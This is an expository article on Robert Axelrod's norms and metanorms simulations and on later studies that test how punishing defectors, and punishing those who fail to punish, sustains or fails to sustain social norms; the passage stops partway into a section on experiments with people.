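# Axelrod's norms game and metanorms game: punishing defectors and those who fail to punish them

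## Axelrod's 1986 simulations

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced the norms game and the metanorms game in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Both are computer models of how a group might hold its members to a shared rule without a central authority to enforce it. In the norms game, players can gain by breaking a rule, and other players who see them do so can punish them at some loss to themselves. In the metanorms game, players can also punish anyone who saw a violation and did not punish it. The rule tended to collapse in the norms game but held in the metanorms game over Axelrod's short runs. Much longer runs have since reversed the metanorms result.

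Axelrod came to the subject from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. Each player can respond to exploitation by withdrawing cooperation in later rounds. In a group, however, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the members who have been cooperating. In a later commentary on his 1986 article, written for the journal that had published it, Axelrod (2006) said that the most straightforward many-person version of the game would not sustain cooperation unless something else prevented free riding, which means enjoying what the group provides without contributing to it.

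### The cost of punishing

A fine or a rebuke can target the defector alone, but whoever delivers it bears the effort or ill will, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper faces the quarrel alone, and everybody behind her gets served sooner. Each person in the queue would therefore prefer that someone else do it, and if they all wait for that, the queue-jumper goes unpunished.

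This is second-order free riding, which Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, describe as cooperating in the main activity but failing to punish those who don't. Second-order free riders enjoy the same order as the punishers but give up less for it, so punishers become rarer wherever people copy the most successful. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, separate an "elemental" dilemma over whether to cooperate from an "instrumental" dilemma over whether to punish, and note that the payoff lost by punishing can undermine the solution to the elemental one.

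People who break a rule may still punish others for breaking it, and people who obey it may punish no one. Axelrod's norms game allows for both, as a model of norms should. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in obeying it, and concluded that hypocrisy, or enforcing a rule while breaking it, may help collective action get started.

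### What counts as a norm

Axelrod defined a norm as existing in a group "to the extent that" people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. This definition depends only on behaviour and makes a norm a matter of degree, so an investigator can track its growth or decline by counting how often people comply and how often violations are punished.

Many philosophers would want more than Axelrod's behavioural definition of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against identifying a norm with a recurrent pattern of behaviour, because some patterns don't depend on what people expect of others. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but would do so whatever others did or thought. The entry describes Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm because they believe that others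 follow it and think they ought to follow it too. Axelrod's definition also excludes toothbrushing, since hardly anyone punishes a neighbour for skipping it. It has more trouble with the entry's example of the Ik, a people among whom starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could oblige them to share their catch. A purely behavioural measure would show the sharing norm as nearly extinct, even though it still explained why the hunters went out alone. This limitation is tolerable in a simulation, because the simulated players have no beliefs about one another.

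Axelrod deliberately gave the players no beliefs. A fully rational player would have to work out what everyone else will do, knowing that everyone else is making the same calculation. Axelrod thought that real people more often proceed by trial and error, and he assumed only that strategies become more common when they do well and rarer when they do badly. This could happen because successful individuals have more offspring, because people keep habits that have served them, or because they imitate those who seem to be doing better. Axelrod thought imitation was the most natural interpretation for norms.

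### The rules of the norms game

Twenty players take part, and each gets four opportunities to defect. With every opportunity comes a number S, the chance that any given other player will see the defection. The program draws S afresh each time, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the player knows S before choosing. Two numbers make up a player's strategy:

- Boldness (B) sets how much exposure the player will risk. The player defects whenever S is lower than B.
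- Vengefulness (V) is the probability that the player punishes a defection it has seen.

When a player defects, the defector gains 3 points, the "temptation", and each of the other nineteen players loses 1 point. A player who punishes a defector loses 2 points, and the defector loses 9. If several observers punish the same defection, the penalties add up. If a player passes up an opportunity to defect, no scores change.

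These payoffs create a social dilemma. An unpunished defection gives the defector 3 points but takes a total of 19 from the other players. If all twenty players defected every time and no one punished, each would gain 12 points by defecting and lose 76 from the others' defections, for a score of −64. If nobody defected, everyone would score 0.

Axelrod illustrated the scoring with a player called Lee, who has a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7.

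| Event | Times | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee defects | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Another player punishes Lee | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Other players defect | 36 | −1 | −36 |
| Lee punishes a defector | 9 | −2 | −18 |
| Lee's score | | | −60 |

Lee ends up almost as badly off as a member of a society with no norm. Most of the loss comes from the thirty-six defections of others, which Lee cannot prevent. Lee could have avoided the 18 points lost by punishing defectors, which would have left a score of −42. The nine punishments could not benefit Lee by improving others' behaviour, since all players keep the same strategies until the four opportunities are over. Any deterrent effect comes later and is shared among everyone.

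Then a new generation replaces the old one. Players whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, players at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The population stays at twenty, but Axelrod did not specify how he kept it there. When Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both models in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, they added or removed players at random.

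Each trait has eight levels, from 0/7 to 7/7, which the program stores as three binary digits, so the two traits allow 64 possible strategies. During copying, every digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping. With six digits per player and twenty players, a little more than one digit flips per generation on average, enough to keep bringing back strategies that selection has removed. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, each time starting with random strategies and continuing for 100 generations.

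### Five runs and three outcomes

The five runs had three different outcomes. One ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which Axelrod read as a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either trait. In the other two, the norm had collapsed, with high boldness and almost no vengefulness.

Axelrod inferred from the way the populations moved that these outcomes were stages of a single process. Vengefulness is widespread at first, so defectors do badly and boldness falls. Vengefulness then gradually declines, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and brings no direct return. Once few players punish, boldness rises again and nothing checks it. On this reading, the runs that ended with both traits low had stopped partway, and all the runs were heading towards the norm's collapse.

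A defector gains 3 points but faces nineteen possible punishers, each of whom sees the defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability V. Each punishment takes away 9 points, so the expected penalty is 19 × 9 × S × V, or 171 × S × V. Defection therefore raises a player's own score only when S × V is less than 1/57. A random starting population has an average vengefulness (V) of one half, so S must be below about 0.035 for a defector to gain. Nearly all boldness lowers a player's score in such a population, and selection removes it quickly.

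The pressure against vengefulness is weaker. If the nineteen other players each have a boldness of one half and four opportunities to defect, they will defect about 38 times. Because they defect when S is low, a given player will see only nine or ten of those defections and would lose 19 points by punishing them all. When boldness has dropped to 1/7, the same player sees on average fewer than one defection per generation and loses about a point and a half by always punishing. Vengeful players therefore still lose ground, but slowly, which fits the long middle stage that Axelrod described. Full boldness is advantageous only after average vengefulness has fallen below about 2 per cent.

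Selection works on relative scores, so a player who gives up 2 points to take 9 from a defector gains on that defector. Galan and Izquierdo point out that punishing a single agent can be an advantage for this reason. But the punisher falls behind everyone who wasn't involved, and loses more points with each further defector punished, so vengeful players do worse in most states of the population. Galan and Izquierdo agree with Axelrod that the norm should collapse, but observe that five runs with such different endings were weak evidence for it.

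### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod took his remedy from an incident in Texas in 1930, when a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a Black prisoner inside. A witness heard a man in the crowd call the fire a shame, and saw someone immediately knock him down with a bottle, breaking several of his teeth. The man was punished for failing to support the mob, though he had done nothing to stop it.

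The details match the riot in Sherman, Texas, on 9 May 1930. The prisoner was George Hughes, a farm labourer on trial for an alleged assault on his white employer's wife. Congresswoman Johnson (2022) told the US House of Representatives that officers had moved Hughes to a vault to protect him from the crowd, and that he was still inside when the building burned. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, fourteen men were indicted for crimes connected with the riot, and only two were convicted. The norm in this case was white Southerners' use of lynching to maintain their rule. A norm in Axelrod's sense can therefore be monstrous, and the mechanism he drew from the case works for any rule that people are prepared to enforce.

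Axelrod called it a metanorm, a norm that people who see a defection must punish it, which others enforce by punishing those who do not. He also found it in communist states, where the authorities accused someone and called on others to join in, and where staying silent counted as an offence against the group. His third example was diplomatic. After the Soviet Union backed the suppression of Poland's Solidarity movement, the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies refused because they did not want to bear the cost of punishing the Soviet Union. The United States then imposed sanctions on foreign companies that kept selling the parts.

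The Texas case, in which one private person struck another, most closely resembles the game. In the other two cases, a government applied the pressure, and a government has means that none of the game's twenty equal players has.

### The metanorms game

Axelrod added the metanorm to the simulation as one extra step. When a player sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the other players except the defector may notice the omission, with the same probability S that applied to the defection. A player who notices can metapunish, which lowers their own score by 2 points and that of the player who failed to punish by 9. The other rules and payoffs are unchanged.

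Axelrod also assumed that the probability that a player metapunishes is the same V that governs its punishment of defectors. Under this assumption, called linked vengefulness, a player cannot be strict with defectors and lenient with bystanders, or the reverse. He justified it on psychological grounds, arguing that when a breach makes people especially angry, they are likely to be angry at those who tolerate it too. Later authors have disputed the assumption, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

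The new rule changes the bystander's position completely. Take a player who has just seen a defection. Leaving out the defector and the player itself, eighteen others might catch it staying silent. Each does so with probability S and then metapunishes with probability V, at 9 points a time, so silence has an expected cost of

18 × 9 × S × V = 162 × S × V.

An observer who punishes the defector loses 2 points, so punishing is the better choice whenever S × V is greater than 2/162, or 1/81. If average vengefulness is one half, this holds for any S above about 0.025. At the same vengefulness and an S of 0.25, an observer who doesn't punish loses about 20 points on average instead of 2.

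The norm became established in all five runs of the metanorms game, which ended with high vengefulness and very little boldness. Players had a strong reason to punish defectors, so vengefulness stayed high, which made boldness unprofitable. The slow decay that had undone the norm in the norms game did not appear within the 100 generations.

Axelrod held that the metanorm works only if the starting conditions are favourable enough, and in particular if there is enough vengefulness to begin with. This is consistent with the formula, since when V is zero nobody metapunishes and staying silent carries no penalty. Linked vengefulness makes the requirement stricter, because a player who is readier to punish defectors is also readier to metapunish, and a lenient population has many silent observers to metapunish, at a loss of 2 points each. For a single defection by someone else, a given player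 catches an expected 18 × S × S × (1 − V) silent observers. When average V is below about 0.19, the points a player loses by metapunishing them exceed the points saved by not staying silent, so extra vengefulness lowers the player's own score, however visible the defection. (With relative scores, the threshold is roughly 0.15.) Random starting populations have an average V near one half, well above this threshold, but a society in which almost nobody punishes would start below it, and the metanorm would not raise it above.

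The scheme also has a gap, because players risk metapunishment for failing to punish a defector but risk nothing for failing to metapunish. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, observes that metapunishing only lowers the payoff of the player who does it, so selection should drive it out unless it is tied to a trait that raises payoffs. Axelrod's model ties it to vengefulness, which also makes players punish defectors and so protects them from metapunishment. Without this link, a player could punish every defector, never metapunish, and do better than those who did both. As such players multiplied, the threat of metapunishment that had made them punish defectors would fade.

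Adding a rule against failing to metapunish would not solve this problem, because someone would have to enforce that rule too. Henrich and Boyd point out more generally that each added layer of punishers moves the free-rider problem up one level, and that in any interaction with a fixed number of stages, nobody can punish those who shirk at the last stage.

Axelrod discussed seven supports for norms besides metanorms: the dominance of one group over another, the internalisation of a norm so that breaking it feels wrong, deterrence, social proof (using other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own), membership in groups, law, and reputation.

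## Longer runs and mathematical analysis

Axelrod based his case for metanorms on five runs of 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo ran their rebuilt versions of both games 1,000 times each, for up to a million generations. They counted the norm as established when average boldness was at most 2/7 and average vengefulness at least 5/7, and as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7.

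In the norms game, the norm collapsed in almost every run, as Axelrod had concluded it would. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place in almost every run at generation 100, as he had described, but it collapsed in most runs over the following hundreds of thousands of generations. Galan and Izquierdo said they were not criticizing Axelrod, because their analysis took far more computing power than anyone had in 1986.

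### Why the starting population stops mattering

The state of the population is the list of its twenty players' strategies. With 64 possible strategies, there are 64²⁰ states, or about 10³⁶. Any digit of any strategy can flip during copying, so the population can move from any state to any other in a single generation, though the chance may be tiny. In the long run, the population therefore spends a fixed share of its time in each state, regardless of where it started. There are too many states to calculate these shares directly, so Galan and Izquierdo estimated them from their long runs.

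The favourable starting conditions that Axelrod thought the metanorm needed therefore help only for a time. In the long run, a population spends the same share of its time in collapse whether it starts with no vengefulness or a great deal.

The mathematical result doesn't show how long this takes. A direct jump from no boldness and full vengefulness to the exact opposite would require all 120 digits in the population to flip at once, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴⁰, but the populations that collapsed did so in smaller steps.

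This all depends on mutation. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online appendix on the game's mathematics, points out that without mutation, a population whose members all had the same strategy could never change, so the starting conditions would matter permanently. In 2010, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues ran the metanorms game without mutation in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*. Vengefulness stayed high in almost every run, but some populations also kept high boldness because the most vengeful players at the start happened to be bold.

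### The two stable states

Galan and Izquierdo looked for states that would resist a mutation. They called a state evolutionarily stable if all players have the same expected score and if any single player who changes strategy would then have a lower expected score than each of the others, whose expected scores would still be equal to one another. To make the algebra manageable, they let boldness and vengefulness take any value between 0 and 1.

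The norms game has only one such state, full collapse. Suppose everyone has the same boldness, B, and each player gets one opportunity to defect. A player who always punishes loses an expected 19 × B² points by punishing, while each of the others loses an expected 4.5 × B² to those punishments. Vengefulness therefore lowers a player's score relative to the others whenever B is above zero. Once vengefulness disappears, boldness rises to its maximum.

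In the metanorms game, full collapse of the norm is also stable. A single fully vengeful player in a collapsed population would lose about 247 points per round of opportunities by punishing defectors and silent observers, but would lower each other player's score by only 58.5. In a fully bold population, vengefulness is an advantage only when its average is above about 0.16, so several vengeful players would have to appear at nearly the same time to restore the norm.

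In the other stable state, the norm is in place, with vengefulness (V) at 1 and boldness (b) very low. The level of b can be found from the payoff to a player who becomes slightly bolder than the rest and so commits an extra defection when the chance of being seen (S) is about b. The defection gains the player 3 points and brings an expected penalty of 171 × S × V = 171b, so the player's score changes by an expected 3 − 171b.

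Selection compares this with what happens to the others. Each of them loses 1 point from the defection and, with probability b, sees it and loses another 2 by punishing, an expected change of −1 − 2b. Extra boldness spreads as long as the defector comes out ahead of the others, and stops spreading when the two changes are equal:

3 − 171b = −1 − 2b

169b = 4

b = 4/169, or about 0.024.

A player who cared only about their own score would stop raising their boldness when 3 − 171b = 0, at b = 1/57, or about 0.018. Between 0.018 and 0.024, defecting lowers the defector's own score but lowers everyone else's by more. The stable state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

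Stability in this sense protects a population against one mutant at a time, but in a long run mutants keep appearing. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) reports a similar limit in a model of trading AI agents, where a recursive form of norm enforcement withstands rare mutants but not persistent mutation in a finite population.

### How an established norm collapses

The stable state in which the norm holds lies close to a region from which the population slides towards the norm's collapse. When boldness is very low, players defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. An observer who does not punish such a defection is just as unlikely to be noticed. Punishing still loses the observer 2 points, and the only reason to do it is to avoid metapunishment, so lenient players do better than vengeful ones.

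With vengefulness at 1, leniency becomes advantageous when boldness falls below about 0.014, not far under the stable level of 0.024. This threshold rises as vengefulness declines, because the same trait governs metapunishment. It is about 0.035 at an average vengefulness of one half and about 0.12 at one quarter. When too few players punish, boldness becomes advantageous again and the norm collapses.

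The computer model has only eight levels of boldness, which makes the first part of this slide easier. No player can have a boldness of 0.024, since the lowest levels are 0 and 1/7 (about 0.143). In a highly vengeful population, a boldness of 1/7 does worse than 0, and selection removes it. Nobody then defects, everyone scores zero, and vengefulness has no effect on a player's success. Average vengefulness can then drift up or down through mutation and chance in copying. If a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is still high, selection works against lenient observers and restores the norm, but if vengefulness has fallen far enough, the mutant prospers.

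Axelrod's description left unclear what happens when all scores are equal. The standard deviation is then zero, so every player technically scores "at least one standard deviation above the average" and qualifies for two copies. Galan and Izquierdo copied everyone twice and then removed half of the copies at random. They warned that another procedure could change the long-term results significantly.

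Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each player once when all scores were equal. Only 128 of their 1,000 runs (13 per cent) had collapsed after a million generations, compared with nearly 70 per cent in Galan and Izquierdo's version. They describe one generation under the double-copying rule in which average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 although nobody had defected. Copying each player once removes this source of random change.

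The copying rule may not explain the whole difference. Axelrod gave each digit a 1 per cent chance of flipping, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe a 1 per cent chance of flipping one digit each time a player reproduces, which would make mutations several times rarer. Even so, the norm was less secure in their runs than Axelrod's five successes suggested.

### Changing the assumptions

Galan and Izquierdo also varied the model's settings, running each variation 1,000 times for up to 200,000 generations. They first cut the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001, so that a mutation occurred about once every eight generations. The norm collapsed much sooner, and the collapse lasted longer. Frequent mutation protects an established norm by producing occasional defectors, which allow selection to remove lenient players before they become too common. With fewer mutations, vengefulness can drift for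 longer before selection acts on it.

This relationship does not hold at every mutation rate. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports the following results from runs of a million generations, in which each player was again copied once when all scores were equal.

| Mutation rate | Number of runs | Runs ending in collapse |
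|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 13% |
| About 0.005 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | None |

The peak near 0.005 is based on only ten runs, and Mahmoud and colleagues left the exact relationship open. The result at the lowest rate probably occurs because, with single copying, a population without defectors can change only through mutation. Very rare mutations would then slow both the loss of vengefulness and the arrival of bold players.

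Galan and Izquierdo next tried milder metapunishment, which they thought more realistic. In one round, a player can gain 3 points by defecting but could in principle lose 171 to punishment and 3,078 to metapunishment. They borrowed an example from Yamagishi and Takahashi, who had built a similar model. People may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining. Galan and Izquierdo cut both metapunishment payoffs to a tenth, so that the metapunisher lost 0.2 points and the player who had failed to punish lost 0.9.

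The norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. An observer still lost 2 points by punishing a defector, but now lost an average of only 16.2 × S × V points by staying silent. Punishing was therefore the better choice only when S × V exceeded 10/81, or about 0.12, up from 1/81. At a boldness of 0.024, no defection is visible enough to come close to that threshold, even when everyone is fully vengeful, so the stable state with the norm in place disappears. Mahmoud and colleagues considered this result obvious, since an observer could lose more by punishing than by being caught staying silent. But it shows that metapunishment must be severe as well as common, and severe penalties for bystanders are hard to find in everyday life.

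Galan and Izquierdo's third change, raising the temptation to defect from 3 points to 10, had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost every run. The stable level of boldness rose to 11/169, or about 0.065, so defections were easier to see and observers who ignored them ran a greater risk of being punished.

The eight-level version of the model strengthens this effect. With a temptation of 3, a boldness of 1/7 scores higher than no boldness only after average vengefulness has fallen to a little over a third. With a temptation of 10, it does so once average vengefulness falls below about nine-tenths. At the higher temptation, mild defectors therefore keep appearing while there are still plenty of players to punish them. Lighter punishment had much the same effect as a higher temptation. Galan and Izquierdo stressed that these results still depend on linked vengefulness.

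Finally, they replaced Axelrod's rule for choosing who reproduces with three others:

- In a random tournament, the program draws two players at random and copies the one with the higher score, repeating this twenty times.
- In roulette-wheel selection, a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to how far their score exceeds the lowest score in the population.
- In average selection, players who score at or above the average leave two copies and the rest leave none, after which the program adjusts the population to twenty at random.

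All three rules favour successful players, as Axelrod intended, but they add more chance to each generation than his does. Vengefulness can drift further while scores are equal, so the population leaves the established norm more easily. Under the random tournament, the norm collapsed quickly, and the long-run probability that it would be in a collapsed state was close to one.

### Whether the long run matters

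Galan and Izquierdo defended long runs against the objection that societies change too much for a fixed model's eventual behaviour to tell us anything about them. They argued that the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, so nobody can say in advance which runs are too long. They added that a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse, and that one hardly needs a model to show this. Only long-run behaviour can show whether metanorms prevent a collapse, and researchers often cannot tell whether that behaviour is important until they have studied it.

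The objection still has some force against the runs with Axelrod's own settings. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, those populations took about 300,000 generations to approach collapse. If a generation represented a week of people observing and imitating one another, that would be more than 5,700 years, and few norms face the same temptations and penalties for so long. The objection is much weaker against the runs with milder metapunishment or tournament selection, where the norm collapsed early.

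### Copying and learning

Axelrod preferred to think of selection as imitation, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested versions in which players stay in the game and change their strategies. When low scorers copied the single most successful player, the norm appeared at first but collapsed over a million rounds. The top scorer was sometimes a player who had saved points by not punishing others and had escaped metapunishment by luck. Once everyone copied that player, too few players were left to enforce the norm. When low scorers instead copied a random player with an above-average score, the norm held in every run.

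It failed again, with every run ending in collapse, when Mahmoud and colleagues removed an unrealistic feature of the original game, in which a player can metapunish someone for ignoring a defection that the metapunisher never saw. If metapunishers must have seen the defection themselves, the chance of being seen, S, counts twice, and the expected penalty for not punishing falls from 162 × S × V to 162 × S² × V. Even with full vengefulness, punishing is then the better choice only when S is above 1/9, up from 1/81.

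The norm survived this restriction when players learned from their own experience. Players with below-average scores moved each trait up or down by one level, depending on how defecting, punishing and staying silent had affected their scores. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the norm's survival to these gradual changes, because a lenient mutant could shift the others only slightly before they corrected course. Their algorithm also favours enforcement because a low-scoring player who has neither punished anyone nor suffered metapunishment becomes more vengeful by default. This directly opposes the drift that undermines the norm in Axelrod's version.

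### Players on networks

In all these versions, every player can watch every other. Galán and colleagues placed 50 players on networks, where they could punish only those to whom they had a direct link. A metapunisher needed links to both the defector and the observer who failed to punish, so metapunishment required a triangle of connected players. A defection still harmed the whole population. The researchers sampled 6,000 networks of several kinds and ran the game for 50,000 generations, with players copying successful neighbours.

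Triangles matter because an observer who stays silent can be punished only by neighbours shared with the defector. If there are c of these neighbours, a silent observer loses 9 × c × S × V on average, so punishing is better when S × V is greater than 2/(9c). In Axelrod's group of twenty, c is 18 and the threshold is 1/81. With two common neighbours it rises to 1/9, and with none an observer can ignore the defection without risk.

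The simulations followed this pattern. Among networks with the same average number of links, those with more triangles kept the norm in place more of the time. Adding links without adding triangles had the opposite effect. Extra neighbours mean more defectors to punish, and they make boldness riskier, so the remaining defections are harder to see. Galán and colleagues illustrated the range with three networks. The norm was collapsed 95 per cent of the time on one and about half the time on another, and it was in place 95 per cent of the time on the third. Some sparse networks sustained the norm where the mathematical analysis had predicted collapse, perhaps because they contained denser clusters in which the norm could take hold.

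In an earlier study with 2,000 players, Sobkowicz had found that the number of neighbours mattered most and the type of network made little difference. Differences in the rules of the two games explain much of this disagreement. In Sobkowicz's version, any neighbour of a lenient player could metapunish them, even without a link to the defector, so triangles had no special role. Only the first neighbour to notice a defection punished it, and a player with few neighbours was more likely to escape punishment altogether. Norm-breaking therefore persisted in sparse networks even where the penalty was larger than the gain.

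## Other models and experiments with people

Galan and Izquierdo changed many of the game's settings but kept punishing and metapunishing linked through a single trait, vengefulness. Axelrod expected the norm to collapse without this link, because players would first stop metapunishing and then stop punishing defectors.

Axelrod never simulated the willingness to punish defectors and the willingness to punish those who tolerate them as separate traits. He relied on his guess that people's anger at a violation extends to those who tolerate it. Later researchers tested separately whether he was right about people and whether the norm could survive in the model without linking the two traits.

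### Separating the two traits

Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, gave each player a third trait, metavengeance, which set the probability of metapunishing and evolved independently of vengefulness. They kept Axelrod's twenty players, payoffs and 1 per cent mutation rate. They ran this unlinked version and the linked version, in which vengefulness also sets the probability of metapunishing, 100 times each for 1,000 generations.

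The norm emerged in both versions, with no significant difference in boldness, vengefulness or the number of defections. In the unlinked version, where vengefulness and metavengeance are separate traits, metavengeance was about 40 per cent lower than vengefulness. Prietula and Conway concluded that the norm can emerge without the link, and that separate traits let a group enforce its norm more efficiently because it spends less effort punishing bystanders.

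Moderate metavengeance is enough because an average of one half still makes punishing defectors the better choice for nearly every value of S. An observer's risk in staying silent now depends on the others' metavengeance instead of their vengefulness. Metapunishing also loses a player few points once the norm is in place, because few observers stay silent. If every player has a boldness of 1/7 and a vengefulness of 0.9, a player who always metapunishes loses about a quarter of a point per generation by doing so, compared with a point and a half for always punishing defectors.

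Selection against metavengeance is therefore weak, and random mutation pulls its average towards one half. If vengefulness averaged about 0.85, a metavengeance level 40 per cent lower would be about 0.5. Mutation alone could produce that level, so it may not be a sign of efficient enforcement.

Galan and Izquierdo thought an unlinked norm was unlikely to last, because players who obeyed it without enforcing it would score higher than those who did both. Prietula and Conway, who do not cite them, found the opposite over a much shorter period. They stopped at 1,000 generations because their results had settled by then, but Galan and Izquierdo's linked populations had also looked stable early on and took hundreds of thousands of generations to collapse.

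Over such a long period, the mathematics supports Galan and Izquierdo's conclusion. If everyone always punishes defectors, there are no silent observers to metapunish, so a mutant who would never metapunish scores exactly as well as everyone else. The established norm therefore does not meet their definition of an evolutionarily stable state, in which every mutant must do worse than the rest, but full collapse does. Metavengeance can drift down until observers are able to ignore defections without being punished, which is the first step in the unravelling that Axelrod described. Frequent mutation slows this drift by bringing metapunishers back.

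The two teams also used different methods of reproduction. Prietula and Conway paired successful players and mixed their traits, whereas Axelrod's players passed on whole strategies. Mixing makes it harder for a profitable combination, such as punishing defectors but never metapunishing, to spread intact.

### Two groups of unequal power

Axelrod also simulated two groups that differed in size and strength. In Prietula and Conway's reconstruction, the strong group has twenty members and the weak group ten. A defection hurts only members of the other group, and only they can punish it. A strong player who punishes a weak defector takes away the usual 9 points, but a weak player who punishes a strong defector takes away only 3. Players metapunish members of their own group for failing to punish the other group's defectors. They also copy only members of their own group.

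These rules give strong players much less reason than weak players to avoid defecting. A strong defector faces ten possible punishers at 3 points each, so the expected penalty is 30 × S × V, where V is the weak group's vengefulness. A weak defector faces twenty at 9 points each, or 180 × S × V. If average vengefulness is one half in both groups, a strong player gains by defecting whenever S is below 0.2, but a weak player gains only when S is below about 0.033.

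Axelrod found that strength and numbers helped a group only if there were metanorms. The strong group could then restrain the weak group more easily than the weak group could restrain it. Without metanorms, even members of the strong group left punishment to one another, and both groups became bold.

Prietula and Conway ran the game 100 times for 1,000 generations and counted a norm as established when a group's average boldness fell below 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 7. Linked metapunishment lowered boldness, but neither group's average fell below 3.5. When they separated the two traits, the weak group's average boldness dropped to 1.61, while the strong group's stayed high. The strong group had become more vengeful towards weak defectors and did little to metapunish its own members.

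In this game, the unlinked traits produced a norm that bound only the weak group, and better enforcement made the outcome less equal. Prietula and Conway describe the strong group's dominance as complete, since its members could defect without being punished.

### Tying punishment to obedience

Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi presented another model in a 1994 chapter called *Evolution of Norms without Metanorms*. According to Galan and Izquierdo, it resembles Axelrod's but links vengefulness to cooperation, so the players who obey the norm also enforce it.

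Setting V = 1 − B in Axelrod's original norms game, with no metapunishment, shows how powerful this assumption is. Suppose that everyone starts with the same boldness, B, and one player becomes slightly bolder. That player gains from extra defections and from punishing less, but suffers more punishment. Per unit of extra boldness, the player's expected score changes by

3 − 171B(1 − B) + 19B².

The expected score of each other player changes by

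−1 − 2B(1 − B) + 4.5B².

Boldness stops changing when the two are equal:

183.5B² − 169B + 4 = 0

B = about 0.024 or 0.90.

When boldness is between about 0.024 and 0.90, bolder players do worse than the others, so boldness falls to about 0.024. It rises to its maximum only if it starts above about 0.90. A random population starts with boldness near one half, so the norm becomes established without anyone punishing those who fail to punish defectors.

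This link between boldness and vengefulness also stops the drift that undermined Axelrod's metanorm. A player with no boldness is fully vengeful by definition, so vengefulness can't decline while nobody defects.

But the link excludes players who obey the norm and leave enforcement to others, and these are the players who create the second-order problem. It also excludes the hypocrites who, in Heckathorn's analysis, may help collective action get started. Prietula and Conway likewise cite models in which cheaters bear some of the cost of punishing. Both links make enforcement easier by ruling out a strategy that real people could adopt.

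### Moralists and the regress

In 1992, the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a strategy that avoids the regress in which each rule about punishing needs another to enforce it. Their "moralists" cooperate, punish anyone who does not, and punish anyone who fails to punish when the strategy requires it.

A moralist punishes defectors, anyone who fails to punish a defector, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. The group doesn't need a new rule for each level of punishment, because failing to enforce the rule also breaks it.

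A simple calculation shows how this can hold together. Take a group of n moralists who notice every breach. Punishing someone costs k points, each punishment takes p points from its target, and the group meets for another round with probability w. A member who skips a required punishment saves k now but can expect to lose w × (n − 1) × p in the next round. Carrying out the punishment is therefore better whenever

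k < w × (n − 1) × p.

The condition is the same whether the target is a defector or someone who failed to punish at a much higher level. With Axelrod's values (k = 2, p = 9 and n = 20), it becomes 2 < 171w, which holds if w, the chance of another round, is above about 1.2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that nearly everyone is already a moralist. A single moralist among nineteen defectors would have to punish all of them and lose 38 points per round. Henrich and Boyd, citing the 1992 paper, note that punishers can become more common at first, but only up to a modest frequency, if they personally gain more from punishing than they lose by it. The moralist strategy therefore better explains how enforcement persists than how it begins.

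The metanorm is also vulnerable to drift. If nobody ever spares a defector, nobody finds out who would punish such leniency, and players who wouldn't can multiply without being worse off. Henrich and Boyd's own answer relies on a weak tendency to copy the majority. Occasions for punishment become rarer at each higher level, so punishers lose less, and even a weak tendency to copy can eventually outweigh that loss.

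Prietula and Conway give an example from the sociologist James Coleman, who described how London investment bankers might enforce a code of ethics. They would refuse to deal with anyone who broke the code or dealt with someone who had broken it. Coleman thought such a system hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members' interests were very similar. Other critics whom Prietula and Conway cite object that metanorms are seldom documented, or that the reasoning is circular because monitors also need a reason to monitor.

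### Enforcing harmful norms

The moralist condition does not require the norm to be useful. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The "anything else" could be a style of dress, a food taboo or a custom that leaves every member worse off.

Suppose twenty moralists must each perform a ritual that benefits nobody, and each loses 50 points by performing it. Anyone who refuses avoids this loss but loses 171 points if all the others punish the refusal. Each member therefore does better by performing the ritual, though all would gain if the group abandoned it. Even a member who secretly dislikes the ritual has to punish those who refuse, because failing to punish them is also an offence.

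Gintis (2001) also shows, in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, that norms which lower both individual and group payoffs can be stable, so punishment can preserve harmful norms. Prietula and Conway suggest that competition between groups may correct this, because groups with useful norms may outcompete groups with harmful ones. This works only if groups have different norms and the differences affect which groups do well.

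### Whether people punish non-punishers

Both Axelrod's metanorm and the moralist strategy need people who will punish those who fail to punish. In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) looked for such people in three experiments. Participants played a cooperative game in which they could punish and reward one another, first for how they had cooperated and then for how they had punished and rewarded others.

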